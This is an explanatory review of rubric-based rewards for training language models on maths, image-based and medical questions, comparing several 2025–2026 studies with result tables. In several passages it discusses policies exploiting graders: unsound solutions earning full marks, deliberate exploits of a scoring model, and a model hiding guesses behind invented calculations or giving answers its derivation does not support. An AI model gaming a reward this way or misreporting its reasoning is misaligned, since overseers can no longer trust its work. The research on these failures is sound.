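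Blind guessing would do much worse on a competition like AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and 64 guesses cover 6.4% of the range. But a model can beat blind guessing without memorising a problem, for instance by recognising that the answer must be small or even. The 20-point difference supports the recall explanation but doesn't prove it, and Yuan and colleagues call the link to memorisation indirect.

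Related models provide more direct evidence of memorisation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. The Qwen model also completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems exactly, but none from AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release.

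Yuan and colleagues trained a newer Qwen model and tested it on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. If that model's earlier training data also included these problems, both policies started with the same memorised answers, so the comparison between rewards is still reasonably fair, but the absolute scores are too high. A policy that had memorised a complete solution could even pass a check for soundness.

### Why an accuracy reward helps only partly

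An accuracy reward does favour sound derivations on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, show this with a short calculation for GRPO. Let $p$ be the share of completions with a sound derivation, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound derivation ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that an unsound one does. In a large group, the average advantages are

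$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{unsound}} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, training pushes towards sound derivations.

Suppose 30% of the derivations are sound, 90% of those lead to the right answer, and 20% of the unsound ones do too. The average advantage is then 1.00 for a sound derivation and −0.43 for an unsound one. Now suppose the model can recall the answer, so that 80% of the unsound derivations also reach it. The advantages shrink to 0.19 and −0.08. Training therefore favours sound reasoning least on the problems where miracle steps are most likely.

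In the first case, an unsound derivation that happens to reach the right answer gets the same advantage as a sound one, 1.20. Training makes such derivations rarer only because most unsound attempts reach a wrong answer.

Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model rewarded for correct answers with the base model it was trained from. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a correct answer and a sound derivation. A smaller model graded the derivations, and they checked its judgments by hand. The trained model solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Since the accuracy reward already improved soundness here, the question is whether a rubric reward would improve it more.

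### A reward model that marks out of ten

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. Its instructions were to avoid vague terms such as "rigor", to describe actions a marker can observe, such as writing the distance formula correctly, and to accept any valid method. In a sample rubric for proving that four points form a square, stating a strategy earns 1 point, establishing the necessary properties earns 6, and linking them to the conclusion earns 3. Showing only that all four sides are equal does not earn the full 6, because a rhombus also has equal sides.

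Gemini then marked a large set of solutions against these rubrics. People checked 1,320 of the marks and found 12 too high and 7 too low. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to reproduce the marks, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the reward was 1 minus a tenth of the difference between the model's mark and Gemini's, so a mark of 7 where Gemini gave 9 earned 0.8.

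The finished reward model takes the problem, the rubric and the solution as input and gives one overall mark, which is a form of implicit aggregation. Its prompt has no separate place for the reference answer. A mostly sound solution with an error in the last line might therefore earn 7 or 8 points, whereas an accuracy reward would give it zero.

Yuan and colleagues tested how well this model detects false positives compared with a process reward model, which scores individual steps, and a generic verifier, which only accepts or rejects a solution. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged solutions that are false positives, with recall, the share of false positives that the grader flags.

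| Grader | F1 |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 0.381 |
| Generic verifier | 0.549 |
| Rubric reward model | 0.693 |

If a grader's precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.693 means that it misses about three in ten false positives and that about three in ten of its flags are wrong. The marks still help separate false positives from sound solutions, which an accuracy reward cannot do. Of the solutions that the rubric reward model gave 0 points, 98.2% were false positives, compared with 17.6% of those it gave 10. But a policy could learn to produce more of the unsound solutions that get full marks, since they lose no reward.

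### Training on the marks

For the main experiment, Yuan and colleagues drew 10,000 problems from a public collection and removed those where Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference answer, which left about 9,000. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps with PPO, using the same settings except for the reward. One copy received an accuracy reward and the other received the rubric mark.

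PPO avoids a problem that the physics study had with GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation and so turned small differences between wrong answers into full-sized advantages. PPO does not do this division, so a one-point difference in marks stays a tenth as large as the difference between 0 and 10.

Rewarding derivations suits this task better than it suits physics questions with images, because there is no picture to misread. The rubrics also credit specific results that a solution needs, rather than general criteria such as the right unit.

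Yuan and colleagues measured the results in two ways. *Standard Pass@N* is the chance that at least one of N attempts at a problem has the right final answer, averaged over the problems. *Verified Pass@N* counts a correct answer only if Gemini also grades its derivation as sound. The table shows both for AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts per problem. The standard scores are calculated by adding the reported gap to the verified scores.

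| | Accuracy reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Pass@1024 | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Verified Pass@1024 | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 31.2 | 21.3 |
| Verified score as a share of the standard score | 46% | 75% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the verified score rose from about 8 problems to about 19, and the standard score from about 17 to 25. Both gains are large for such a small test. If the rubric-trained policy gained 13 problems on the verified measure and lost 2, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This calculation accounts for luck in the test problems but not for variation between training runs.

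The quality of a typical attempt is hard to infer from a score at N = 1,024. If every problem were equally hard and 3 in 10,000 attempts were sound, Verified Pass@1024 would be about 26%. If 10 in 10,000 were sound, it would be about 64%. A change of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the share of sound attempts could therefore produce the whole reported jump. In practice the policies solve some problems often and others almost never, so the real change is probably larger. But someone who asks the model once should not expect sound solutions to become more than twice as common.

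The rubric-trained policy was also ahead at smaller N on both measures and all four benchmarks, though its advantage grew with N. The other three benchmarks were MATH-500, the AMC 2023 competition and a collection of olympiad problems. The experiment gave similar results with an 8-billion-parameter model.

Giving a model more attempts at a problem does not remove false positives, which are solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares automatic marking of final answers with manual marking of solutions, and the gap between the two scores persists as the number of attempts grows. On AIME, general-purpose models had a higher rate of false positives than models specialised in mathematics.

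### Which errors became rarer

Yuan and colleagues also counted the kinds of false positive that each policy produced.

| Kind | Accuracy reward | Rubric reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 | −71% |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 | −51% |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 | −22% |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 | +76% |

The most serious kind of error fell the most. The kind that rose cannot affect the answer, as in the reflection problem. The rubric-trained policy derived that two rounds return a point to its starting place, so six rounds do too, and gave the right answer. It then applied the process again as a check and made an arithmetic error. The solution counts as a false positive even though its main argument is sound.

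Rubric training also made the solutions longer, which leaves more room for such slips. Yuan and colleagues regard the rise as a side effect of more complete reasoning. That is plausible, but the extra length could also explain some of the accuracy gain, since a model that writes out more steps may calculate more reliably. Rewarding both correct answers and longer solutions would test this.

Yuan and colleagues counted errors only in solutions to which Gemini had given less than full marks, reasoning that a rubric reward cannot correct the others. If training taught the policy to write unsound solutions that earn full marks, the table would omit them and overstate the fall in errors.

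### Gemini's part in the result

Gemini wrote the rubrics, marked the solutions that trained the reward model, and verified the final results. A higher verified score may therefore partly reflect Gemini's preferences.

Two features of the experiment reduce this worry. For the final verification, Gemini received the problem, the reference answer, the solution and a description of the six kinds of false positive, but no rubric. The verification therefore differed from the marking used in training, although the rubrics targeted the same kinds of error. People also checked 859 solutions in which the two policies had reached the right answer.

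| | Accuracy reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers checked | 403 | 457 |
| Sound according to people | 251 (62%) | 304 (67%) |
| Sound according to Gemini | 218 (54%) | 253 (55%) |

Gemini was stricter than the human markers, but about equally strict with both policies. It rejected 16% of the accuracy-trained policy's sound solutions and 17% of the rubric-trained policy's. It also accepted nine unsound solutions, eight of them from the accuracy-trained policy. A bias towards the rubric-trained policy's writing is therefore unlikely to explain the gains.

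The same check suggests a smaller effect on soundness. The markers looked at up to four solutions per problem from each policy. If these were a representative sample of right answers, rubric training raised the share that were sound only from 62% to 67%, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five. But the sample may not be representative. Yuan and colleagues report that rubric training narrowed the gap between the standard and verified scores at every N, which is hard to reconcile with Gemini accepting almost the same share of both policies' right answers in this sample.

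The human check cannot separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of Gemini's knowledge. The accuracy-trained policy learned from 9,000 reference answers, while the rubric-trained policy learned from a reward model trained on the judgments of whole derivations by Gemini, a much stronger model. Yuan and colleagues could have isolated the rubrics by having Gemini mark the same solutions without them, training a second reward model on those marks, and using it to train a third policy. If that policy had done equally well, most of the improvement would be due to Gemini's marking. The detection test cannot separate the two effects either, because the process reward model and the generic verifier differ from the rubric reward model in more than the rubric.

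Gemini also makes some of the mistakes it has to detect. One problem is to find the last digit of the sum of the 2,023rd row of a triangular array of numbers. Gemini found that a function in its solution had the same value at 21 as at 1, and concluded without proof that the values repeat.

### One mark for the solution or one for each step

A mark out of ten still applies to every token of a solution, as an accuracy reward does. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this misdirects training by having a judge assess each step in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were right.

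In their method, a judge links each rubric item to the step it concerns. An item can describe good standard reasoning, a known error or an exceptional insight. Items of the same type split a fixed total equally, with 0.8 for standard reasoning and −1.0 for errors. If a rubric has four standard reasoning items and two error items, a step that satisfies one standard item and commits one error scores 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

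The method then compares that step with the same-numbered step in the other completions. Suppose the third step scores −0.3 in one completion and 0.2 in three others. Normalisation gives the faulty step a value of −1.73. If two of the four answers are right, including the one that follows the faulty step, that completion has an advantage of +1 for its answer. The tokens of its third step receive 1 − 1.73 = −0.73, so training discourages that step, while the +1 still counts in favour of the completion's other steps.

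Xie and colleagues compared this method with training on answers and with giving the whole response a single rubric score, as Gunjal and colleagues do. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Answers, with GRPO | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| Answers, with DAPO | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| One rubric score per response | 69.0% | 73.1% |
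| Rubric scores per step | 72.5% | 75.8% |

When the reward mainly targeted answers, switching from GRPO to DAPO raised the 8B model's accuracy by 8.7 points. Replacing DAPO's answer reward with a single rubric score added only 1.7 points, and less than one point on the 32B model. Yuan and colleagues compared their rubric with an ordinary PPO baseline, so a better algorithm for training on answers might have closed part of the gap they found.

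Scoring each step added another 3.6 points on the 8B model, but the cause of the gain is uncertain. Accuracy fell only to 72.1% when Xie and colleagues merged the rubric and answer rewards into a single number, but to 67.9% when they removed the instruction to write numbered steps. If the merged number applied to the whole response, the numbered format may have contributed more than the separate step scores did.

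In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), small models trained on grade-school problems with rewards for their steps but not their answers often wrote long chains whose steps looked plausible individually but contradicted one another. Training on answers alone produced more faulty derivations and arithmetic errors. Xie and colleagues' method keeps the answer reward, and Yuan and colleagues' reward model evaluates the solution as a whole, so both have some protection against such contradictions.

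Xie and colleagues also checked soundness on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with one attempt each. The policy trained with a single rubric score got 12 answers right, 10 of them without a faulty step, while the policy trained with step scores got 14 right, all without a faulty step. The untrained model's four right answers had no faulty steps either, so a perfect record on so few solutions is weak evidence. The check did not include a policy rewarded only for correct answers, so it cannot show whether either rubric made the derivations sounder than that reward would have.

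## Questions about images: problem-specific rubrics alongside answer checks

When a question comes with an image, a sound derivation depends on facts in the picture, so the derivation is harder for a judge to check. For each problem, Jia and colleagues listed the intermediate results that a good solution should contain, so that a judge could check a derivation without seeing the image. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with a reward that used these checks answered more questions correctly than the same model trained with an accuracy reward, and its derivations supported its answers more often. Training with the same judge but without problem-specific criteria did not improve accuracy.

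### Building a rubric from right answers

Jia and colleagues called their method AutoRubric-R1V in the first version of their paper, from October 2025. They shortened the name to AutoRubric in the revised version, published in July 2026 in the *Findings* of the ACL conference on computational linguistics.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL, a public collection of 38,870 problems with images. Before the main training, a lightly trained version of the model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers discarded those with wrong answers. If at least four solutions remained, GPT-oss 120B compared them and listed the correct steps they had in common. Steps shared by many successful solutions are probably necessary, and leaving out steps that appear in only one solution helps exclude those that may be detours or mistakes.

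One of their examples asks how tall a truck 3.2 metres wide can be if it has to fit through a semicircular tunnel with a radius of 3.4 metres. A rubric for this problem might have three checkpoints (these are invented):

1. Half the truck's width is 1.6 metres.
2. The half-width, the height and the radius form a right triangle, with the radius as its longest side.
3. The height is √(3.4² − 1.6²) = 3 metres.

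During training, a smaller model, GPT-oss 20B, checks which of these a completion contains. It accepts equivalent formulas, but every calculation has to be written out. The reward is

$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{answer}} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\text{checkpoints met}}{\text{checkpoints in the rubric}}$$

Here $r_{\text{answer}}$ is the accuracy reward, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is its weight relative to the checkpoint reward. If $\lambda$ is above 0.5, a right answer always earns more than a wrong one. At 0.3, a wrong answer that meets every checkpoint would earn 0.7, more than the 0.3 for a right answer that meets none.

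When every answer in a group is right, the value of $\lambda$ does not affect the advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the weight. Suppose four completions all answer 3 metres, but one meets no checkpoints and the others meet all three. An accuracy reward alone would produce no update. With the rubric, the completion that meets none has an advantage of −1.73 and the others have 0.58.

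The procedure produced rubrics for 26,144 problems, or 67% of the training set. On the remaining problems, the policy learned only from the answer.

The model could already solve most of these problems about half the time or more, since each rubric required four right answers out of eight. AutoRubric's groups therefore contain right answers more often than those in the physics study, where most groups had none and the rubric rewarded differences between wrong answers. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, all eight completions in a group will be right 43% of the time, and the rubric can then favour the sounder derivations.

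### Shared steps can be shared mistakes

A weakness of this method is that successful solutions can share a mistake. Jia and colleagues instruct GPT-oss to check every calculation, to leave out wrong steps even if several solutions contain them, and to return no rubric if the solutions contradict each other too much. This should catch most arithmetic errors, but GPT-oss reads only text, so it can't check a step against the image.

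In the telescopic door question, for example, one diagonal of each rhombus is 0.4 long, the same as its sides, and the other is about 0.69. The door has 20 rhombuses only if the shorter diagonals lie along its width. Four solutions could reach the right answer by assuming this, without using the picture. "Each rhombus is 0.4 wide" would then become a checkpoint, and training would reward the policy for stating it, whether or not it had used the picture.

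Lucky guesses can also contribute to a rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used the same collection, reports that about 32% of the ViRL problems are multiple choice. A model that guesses among four options gets at least four out of eight right 11% of the time. The filter for right answers doesn't exclude these cases, though many may produce no rubric because guesses are less likely than real solutions to have steps in common.

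A rubric can also be correct but too narrow. If all the successful solutions to the tunnel problem use the right triangle, a completion that uses the equation of a circle may miss a checkpoint even though its method is equally good. This would push the policy towards methods it already uses most often.

People rated a random sample of 100 rubrics at 4.18 out of 5 on average. This suggests most are good, but the average doesn't show how many contain a mistake.

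### Problem-specific and generic criteria

To test whether the checkpoints mattered, Jia and colleagues trained the same model with three rewards. The first was an accuracy reward. The second added a score from the same judge, but with generic criteria instead of checkpoints for each problem. The third was the full AutoRubric reward. In the first version of the paper, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 52.96% with the accuracy reward, 52.56% with the generic judge and 54.81% with the problem-specific rubrics.

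The benchmarks have between about 900 and 4,000 questions each. If the models' results were independent, the random choice of questions would produce a gap of at least 1.85 points less than 1% of the time, but a gap of at least 0.4 points more than half the time. So the problem-specific rubrics probably helped, while the generic judge made no clear difference. This calculation doesn't cover variation between training runs, which could be larger.

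The revised version uses five of the six benchmarks and also reports strict accuracy, which counts a right answer only if the derivation leads to it. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the share of right answers that fail this test.

| Reward | Accuracy | Strict accuracy | Right answers that the derivation does not lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 49.04% | 45.24% | 7.7% |
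| Accuracy reward | 53.75% | 47.06% | 12.4% |
| Accuracy and generic judge | 53.11% | 49.43% | 6.9% |
| Accuracy and problem-specific rubrics | 55.26% | 53.24% | 3.7% |

The accuracy reward raised accuracy by 4.7 points but strict accuracy by only 1.8, so more than half of the accuracy gain came from answers that the model's derivations did not support. With problem-specific rubrics, strict accuracy rose by 8.0 points, more than accuracy did.

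The generic judge again failed to raise accuracy, but it made the derivations more consistent with the answers. A judge can detect a contradiction between a derivation and its answer without information about the problem. A judge without access to the image needs more information to assess whether the derivation is right, and the checkpoints supply it. For the tunnel, it only has to check the derivation for a half-width of 1.6 and a height of 3.

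The checkpoints also gave the judge correct intermediate values, which the generic judge lacked, so the comparison doesn't show that specific criteria are better in themselves. Giving the generic judge a complete reference solution would show how much of the gain came from that information.

Several other experiments favour the problem-specific rubrics. When Jia and colleagues trained on Geometry3K, a separate set of about 2,100 geometry problems, average accuracy on the six benchmarks was 50.96% with rubrics and 49.13% with the accuracy reward. They also varied the share of ViRL problems that had rubrics, testing 0%, 20%, 40% and the full 67%. Accuracy rose with this share, and strict accuracy rose more.

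Additional data also improved accuracy more with rubrics. Training on all the ViRL problems instead of a random tenth raised accuracy from 53.15% to 54.81% with rubrics, but only from 52.42% to 52.96% with the accuracy reward. The rubric-trained model was slightly more accurate after a tenth of the data than the accuracy-trained model was after all of it, though that difference is small enough to be chance. The judge made each training step take about 40% longer, but spending that extra time on more data would probably not have helped the accuracy-trained model much.

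The rubric-trained policy's responses were also longer, so some of the accuracy gain may come from writing out more steps, as in the mathematics experiments.

### When the derivation and the answer disagree

In the first version of the paper, Jia and colleagues also measured how often the model's final answer differed from the one its derivation led to. This happened in 14.7% of the untrained model's responses, 21.8% after training with the accuracy reward and 12.6% after training with AutoRubric. AutoRubric's main effect was to prevent the considerable increase that the accuracy reward caused, since its rate was only about two points below the untrained model's.

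The tunnel problem shows how such a disagreement can arise. The options were 3, 3.4, 4 and 2.8 metres. VL-Rethinker, a model that other researchers had trained to reconsider its answers, calculated a height of 0.4 metres. It then wrote that it would double-check the options and gave the right answer, 3 metres, without recalculating. The accuracy-trained model calculated about 2.88 metres, which was not an option, and chose 2.8. The AutoRubric model correctly calculated 3 metres.

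Multiple-choice questions encourage this behaviour because the options can reveal that a model's result is wrong. Jia and colleagues suggest this is one reason many models had their highest rates of unsupported right answers on WeMath, a mathematics benchmark consisting mostly of multiple-choice questions.

Counting these disagreements can change how models rank. VL-Rethinker scored higher than NoisyRollout on accuracy (54.15% to 52.39%), but NoisyRollout scored higher on strict accuracy (50.66% to 49.22%). AutoRubric had the highest average on both measures, but 2.02% of its responses were right answers with unsupported reasoning, compared with 1.15% for Perception-R1, a less accurate model.

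However, a consistent derivation can still be wrong, like the one that cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. Under the judge's instructions, a derivation with mathematical errors counts as consistent if its conclusion matches the final answer. Suppose a model uses the tunnel's radius as its diameter, calculates a height of 0.57 metres and answers 0.57. The derivation is consistent, even though it is based on a misreading of the problem.

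A policy could even improve its score by hiding its guesses better. When VL-Rethinker calculates 0.4 and answers 3, a reader can see that the answer didn't come from the calculation. If it had invented a calculation that ended in 3, the judge would have found no disagreement, but the derivation would have been more misleading.

Jia and colleagues partly addressed these gaps with a broader score. At several points during training, GPT-4o rated 100 solutions from each policy on a scale from 0 to 1, considering calculation errors, unjustified jumps and whether each step followed from the previous ones. The rubric-trained policy scored higher at every checkpoint except one, and its scores gradually rose, while the other policy's stayed flat or fell slightly. This is better evidence of sound reasoning than consistency alone, and GPT-4o was not the judge used in training. But all the solutions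 came from one benchmark, MathVerse, and the scores came from a single judge, with no human check.

### Three later designs

Three research teams proposed other rubric rewards for questions about images in 2026. Yu and colleagues designed RLR3, which uses rules to check as many criteria as possible. Chen, Li and colleagues (*RuCL*) began with easy criteria and moved on to hard ones. Tian, Li and colleagues (*V-Rubrics*) wrote criteria about what each image shows. The table gives average accuracy in each experiment.

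| Study | Starting model | Training data or test | Before | Accuracy reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Trained on ViRL | 73.5% | 76.4% | 77.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Trained on OpenMMR | 73.5% | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Trained on DeepVision | 73.5% | 77.4% | 78.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Seven benchmarks | 52.23% | 57.13% | 60.06% |
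| Tian and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | General and academic questions | 64.93% | 66.25% | 68.04% |
| Tian and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Mathematics, charts and logic | 58.45% | 61.94% | 62.45% |

The rubric reward had the higher average in every row, but in most rows the accuracy reward alone accounted for more than half of the improvement over the starting model.

### RLR3: rules where possible

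RLR3 is based on the observation that a derivation often contains facts that a program can check, such as whether the tunnel's half-width is 1.6. A language model extracts the half-width from the completion without knowing the right value, and a program compares the extracted value with the right one. For criteria that require interpretation, the model acts as a judge and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. In the data that Yu and colleagues used to train this model for extracting and judging, a program could check about 61% of the criteria.

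The rubric labels each criterion as essential or additional. If a completion fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them, its total reward is zero. When the right answer is an essential criterion, a completion with a wrong answer therefore gets no reward, whatever its other qualities. The physics rubric, by contrast, could give a wrong answer half the full reward.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the scoring model would give credit to bad responses. They wrote 1,000, including some with no final answer, some that were wrong but plausible, and some designed to exploit the scoring model. The table shows how often it gave credit by mistake.

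| Scoring method | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Deliberate exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLR3 | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Scoring model can see the image | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Scoring model can see the right values | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No rule check | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The scoring model gave slightly more undeserved credit when it could see the image. Yu and colleagues suspect that it sometimes solves the problem itself and then credits the response with an answer it doesn't contain. On ordinary responses, all four methods were about 95% accurate, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the difference. The differences are small, and with only 250 responses in each category, some may be due to chance. They could still matter because a policy in training can learn to produce whichever errors the scoring model misses.

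Yu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and reported the one, out of ten, with the highest average on the 15 test benchmarks. Choosing a checkpoint by its test scores inflates the reported accuracy for both rewards. If accuracy fluctuated more under one reward than the other, its scores would be inflated more.

They attribute a smaller gain on OpenMMR to its many visual puzzles, for which it is hard to write good criteria from the final answer alone. But OpenMMR has the largest gain in their results, at 1.7 points. DeepVision has the smallest, at 0.8, and also contains visual puzzles, so the explanation may apply there instead.

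The tests of the scoring model show how reliable the reward was. Yu and colleagues measured the trained policy only by its accuracy, so their results don't show how well it reasoned.

### RuCL: easy criteria first

Chen and colleagues returned to using the same criteria for every problem, which avoids writing thousands of rubrics. Gemini 3 Pro proposed 20 criteria, and the researchers kept six that applied to at least 99% of 2,000 sampled problems. They then grouped the six by how often the untrained model met them.

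| Criterion | Group | Met by the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Describes only what the image shows | Easy | 98.3% |
| Focuses on the relevant part of the image | Easy | 99.4% |
| Answers the question asked | Easy | 86.1% |
| Final answer matches the derivation | Easy | 91.7% |
| Steps follow from one another | Hard | 69.4% |
| Supports its inferences with visual evidence | Hard | 68.6% |

The answer has a weight of 0.7 and the rubric 0.3. At first, only the rubric's easy criteria count. Once the average score on these has stayed at 0.9 or above for 20 training steps, the rubric's weight shifts gradually to the hard criteria, until only those count.

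One of their examples shows the effect on a false positive. In a right triangle, the bisector of angle A meets side BC at D. The ratio of BD to CD is 3 to 2, and D is 8 units from side AB. A point on the bisector is equally far from both sides of the angle, so CD is 8, BD is 12 and BC is 20. The policy confused the areas of two triangles, reached an expression containing an unknown length, and then wrote 20. The judge found that the completion met three of the easy criteria and neither of the hard ones. Early in training, it would earn 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925. By the end of training, it would earn 0.7, compared with 1 for a sound solution.

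The order of the criteria may not explain the difference. According to the table, the untrained model already scored about 0.94 on the easy criteria. If the judge used in training gave similarly high scores, the easy phase could have ended after the minimum of 20 steps. The schedule also tripled the final weight of each hard criterion, from 0.05 under a plain average of all six to 0.15. Training on the two hard criteria from the start would show whether the easy phase contributed anything.

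Chen and colleagues compared their schedule with a plain average, which scored 57.56%, barely above the accuracy reward's 57.13%. This resembles AutoRubric's result with generic criteria, although here a much larger judge could see both the image and the right answer. Shifting weight to the hard criteria linearly gave 58.41%, and shifting it along an S-shaped curve gave 60.06%. Surprisingly, the shape of the curve mattered more than having a schedule at all, though chance may have played a part.

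Nearly half of the final gain over the accuracy reward came from one counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 76.0% to 85.5%. The models Chen and colleagues trained all scored multiples of half a point on this benchmark. That would fit a test of about 200 questions, in which case the gain was about 19 right answers. Another result suggests that the training runs varied a good deal. When the answer's weight in the reward was 0.9 instead of 0.7, accuracy on WeMath fell to 53.78%, below the untrained model's 58.52%. That reward is close to a pure accuracy reward, so there is no obvious reason for it to do so badly.

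Scores on the hard criteria rose during training, but the judge that assigned them also supplied the reward. Apart from these scores and individual examples, Chen and colleagues did not measure reasoning separately from accuracy. The judge may also have missed many misread images. It rated 98.3% of the untrained model's solutions as describing the image correctly, although only 47.9% of the answers were right. The high rate could also mean that the model rarely misread images.

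### V-Rubrics: criteria about the image

Tian and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro look at each image and write roughly seven criteria for the question. Of these criteria, 59% concern what the image shows, 29% the reasoning and 12% the instructions. For example, a criterion about a chart might be that revenue increased by 80% in February. A judge that doesn't see the image then checks whether the response states this. Some criteria describe a common mistake, and a response that makes it loses credit for both the answer and the other criteria.

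The answer and the rubric each have half the weight. The method normalises each criterion separately, as GDPO does with its rewards, and is meant to credit only the part of the response that earned it. If the judge bases its decision on the second sentence, the advantage for that criterion applies only to the tokens up to the end of that sentence, so a correct observation there doesn't reward a mistake in the fifth.

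On general and academic questions, this refinement made little difference. Combining the answer and rubric scores into a single number for the whole response raised accuracy from 66.25% to 67.74%, and the full method raised it to 68.04%.

The gain on these questions also looks smaller when measured against the original model. Before reinforcement learning, Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to imitate 874,000 example responses, which lowered its accuracy on these questions from 67.63% to 64.93%. The rubric-trained model ended only 0.4 points above the original, and the accuracy-trained model ended below it. Some of the rubric's gain may have come from restoring abilities that the imitation stage had damaged.

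The two models also differed in more than their reward. Both trained on the same number of questions, but the accuracy-trained model received about twice as many updates, each based on half as many questions. On mathematics, charts and logic, where the rubric's advantage was only half a point, this difference could matter as much as the reward. The accuracy-trained model did better on some individual tests, including MathVerse (52.16% to 49.37%).

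The method is meant to improve faithfulness to the image, but Tian and colleagues measured only accuracy and illustrated better reasoning with two examples. The reward covers faithfulness only partly, because the judge has no access to the image. It can check whether a response mentions the facts Gemini listed, but it can't detect an invented object unless a criterion covers it. Counting unsupported claims in the responses to test questions would have measured faithfulness more directly.

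The training data makes this experiment relevant to the physics results. In 36% of the examples, the model had failed on all eight attempts before reinforcement learning began, so the rubric must often have provided the only signal. Accuracy still rose overall, which suggests that partial credit for wrong answers need not do harm when the criteria name specific facts from the image. Separate normalisation may also have helped by limiting the rubric's influence. Tian and colleagues did not report results for the hard examples alone, so the improvement may have come mainly from the other 64%.

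## Medicine and science: rubric training tested on exam questions

Many questions in medicine and science have no single answer that a program could check. A good answer to a question about a persistent cough, for example, includes several facts, some advice and perhaps a warning, all of which a rubric can list. Training on such rubrics should improve answers to similar questions, but it is less obviously helpful for exam questions, whose answers are graded only as right or wrong.

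Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with science rubrics, and its score on a graduate-level multiple-choice test rose from 31.7% to 37.6%. Training with a judge's overall rating instead of rubrics produced about four-fifths of that gain. The researchers did not try an accuracy reward.

### Criteria written from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions with reference answers. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones. The rubrics averaged about 7.5 criteria, so most must have been close to the minimum of 7. Each criterion had one of four labels, which the researchers converted into weights.

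The instructions illustrate the labels with a multiple-choice question about stones in the ureter, the tube between the kidney and the bladder. The table paraphrases those criteria.

| Label | Weight | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | Names non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive scan |
| Important | 0.7 | Explains that this scan detects stones of various sizes and compositions |
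| Optional | 0.3 | States clearly that the final answer is (B) |
| Pitfall | 0.9 | Avoids the mistake of not identifying (B) as correct |

If these four criteria were the whole rubric, a response that gave the right answer without explaining it would earn 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76. Three of the criteria concern the answer, and the fourth concerns the explanation. To the extent that the real rubrics resemble this one, training on them includes something close to an accuracy reward.

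The pitfall criteria may have rewarded mistakes. According to the paper, each pitfall describes good behaviour, such as avoiding misinformation, so meeting it adds to the reward. Under the printed instructions, however, pitfalls have the opposite wording, for instance "Does not mention", and a negative weight. If a pitfall kept that wording but received the positive weight, a response would earn 0.9 for making the mistake. In the example, a perfect response would then score 0.69 instead of 1, and an empty one 0.31 instead of 0. A judge that reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score could infer the criterion's meaning from its label, but a fixed formula could not.

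### Results on HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 completions per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, 5,000 clinical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. They had chosen the science training questions to match GPQA-Diamond's subjects, so the science evaluation tests how the policies handle a new format more than a new subject.

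The table gives the scores that Gunjal and colleagues obtained with each reward.

| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.7% | 31.7% |
| None (the developer's instruction-tuned version) | 22.7% | 35.0% |
| Overall rating from 1 to 10 | 25.5% | 34.8% |
| Overall rating by comparison with the reference answer | 28.9% | 36.5% |
| Four generic criteria | 12.5% | 31.7% |
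| Question-specific rubric, explicit aggregation | 29.7% | 36.9% |
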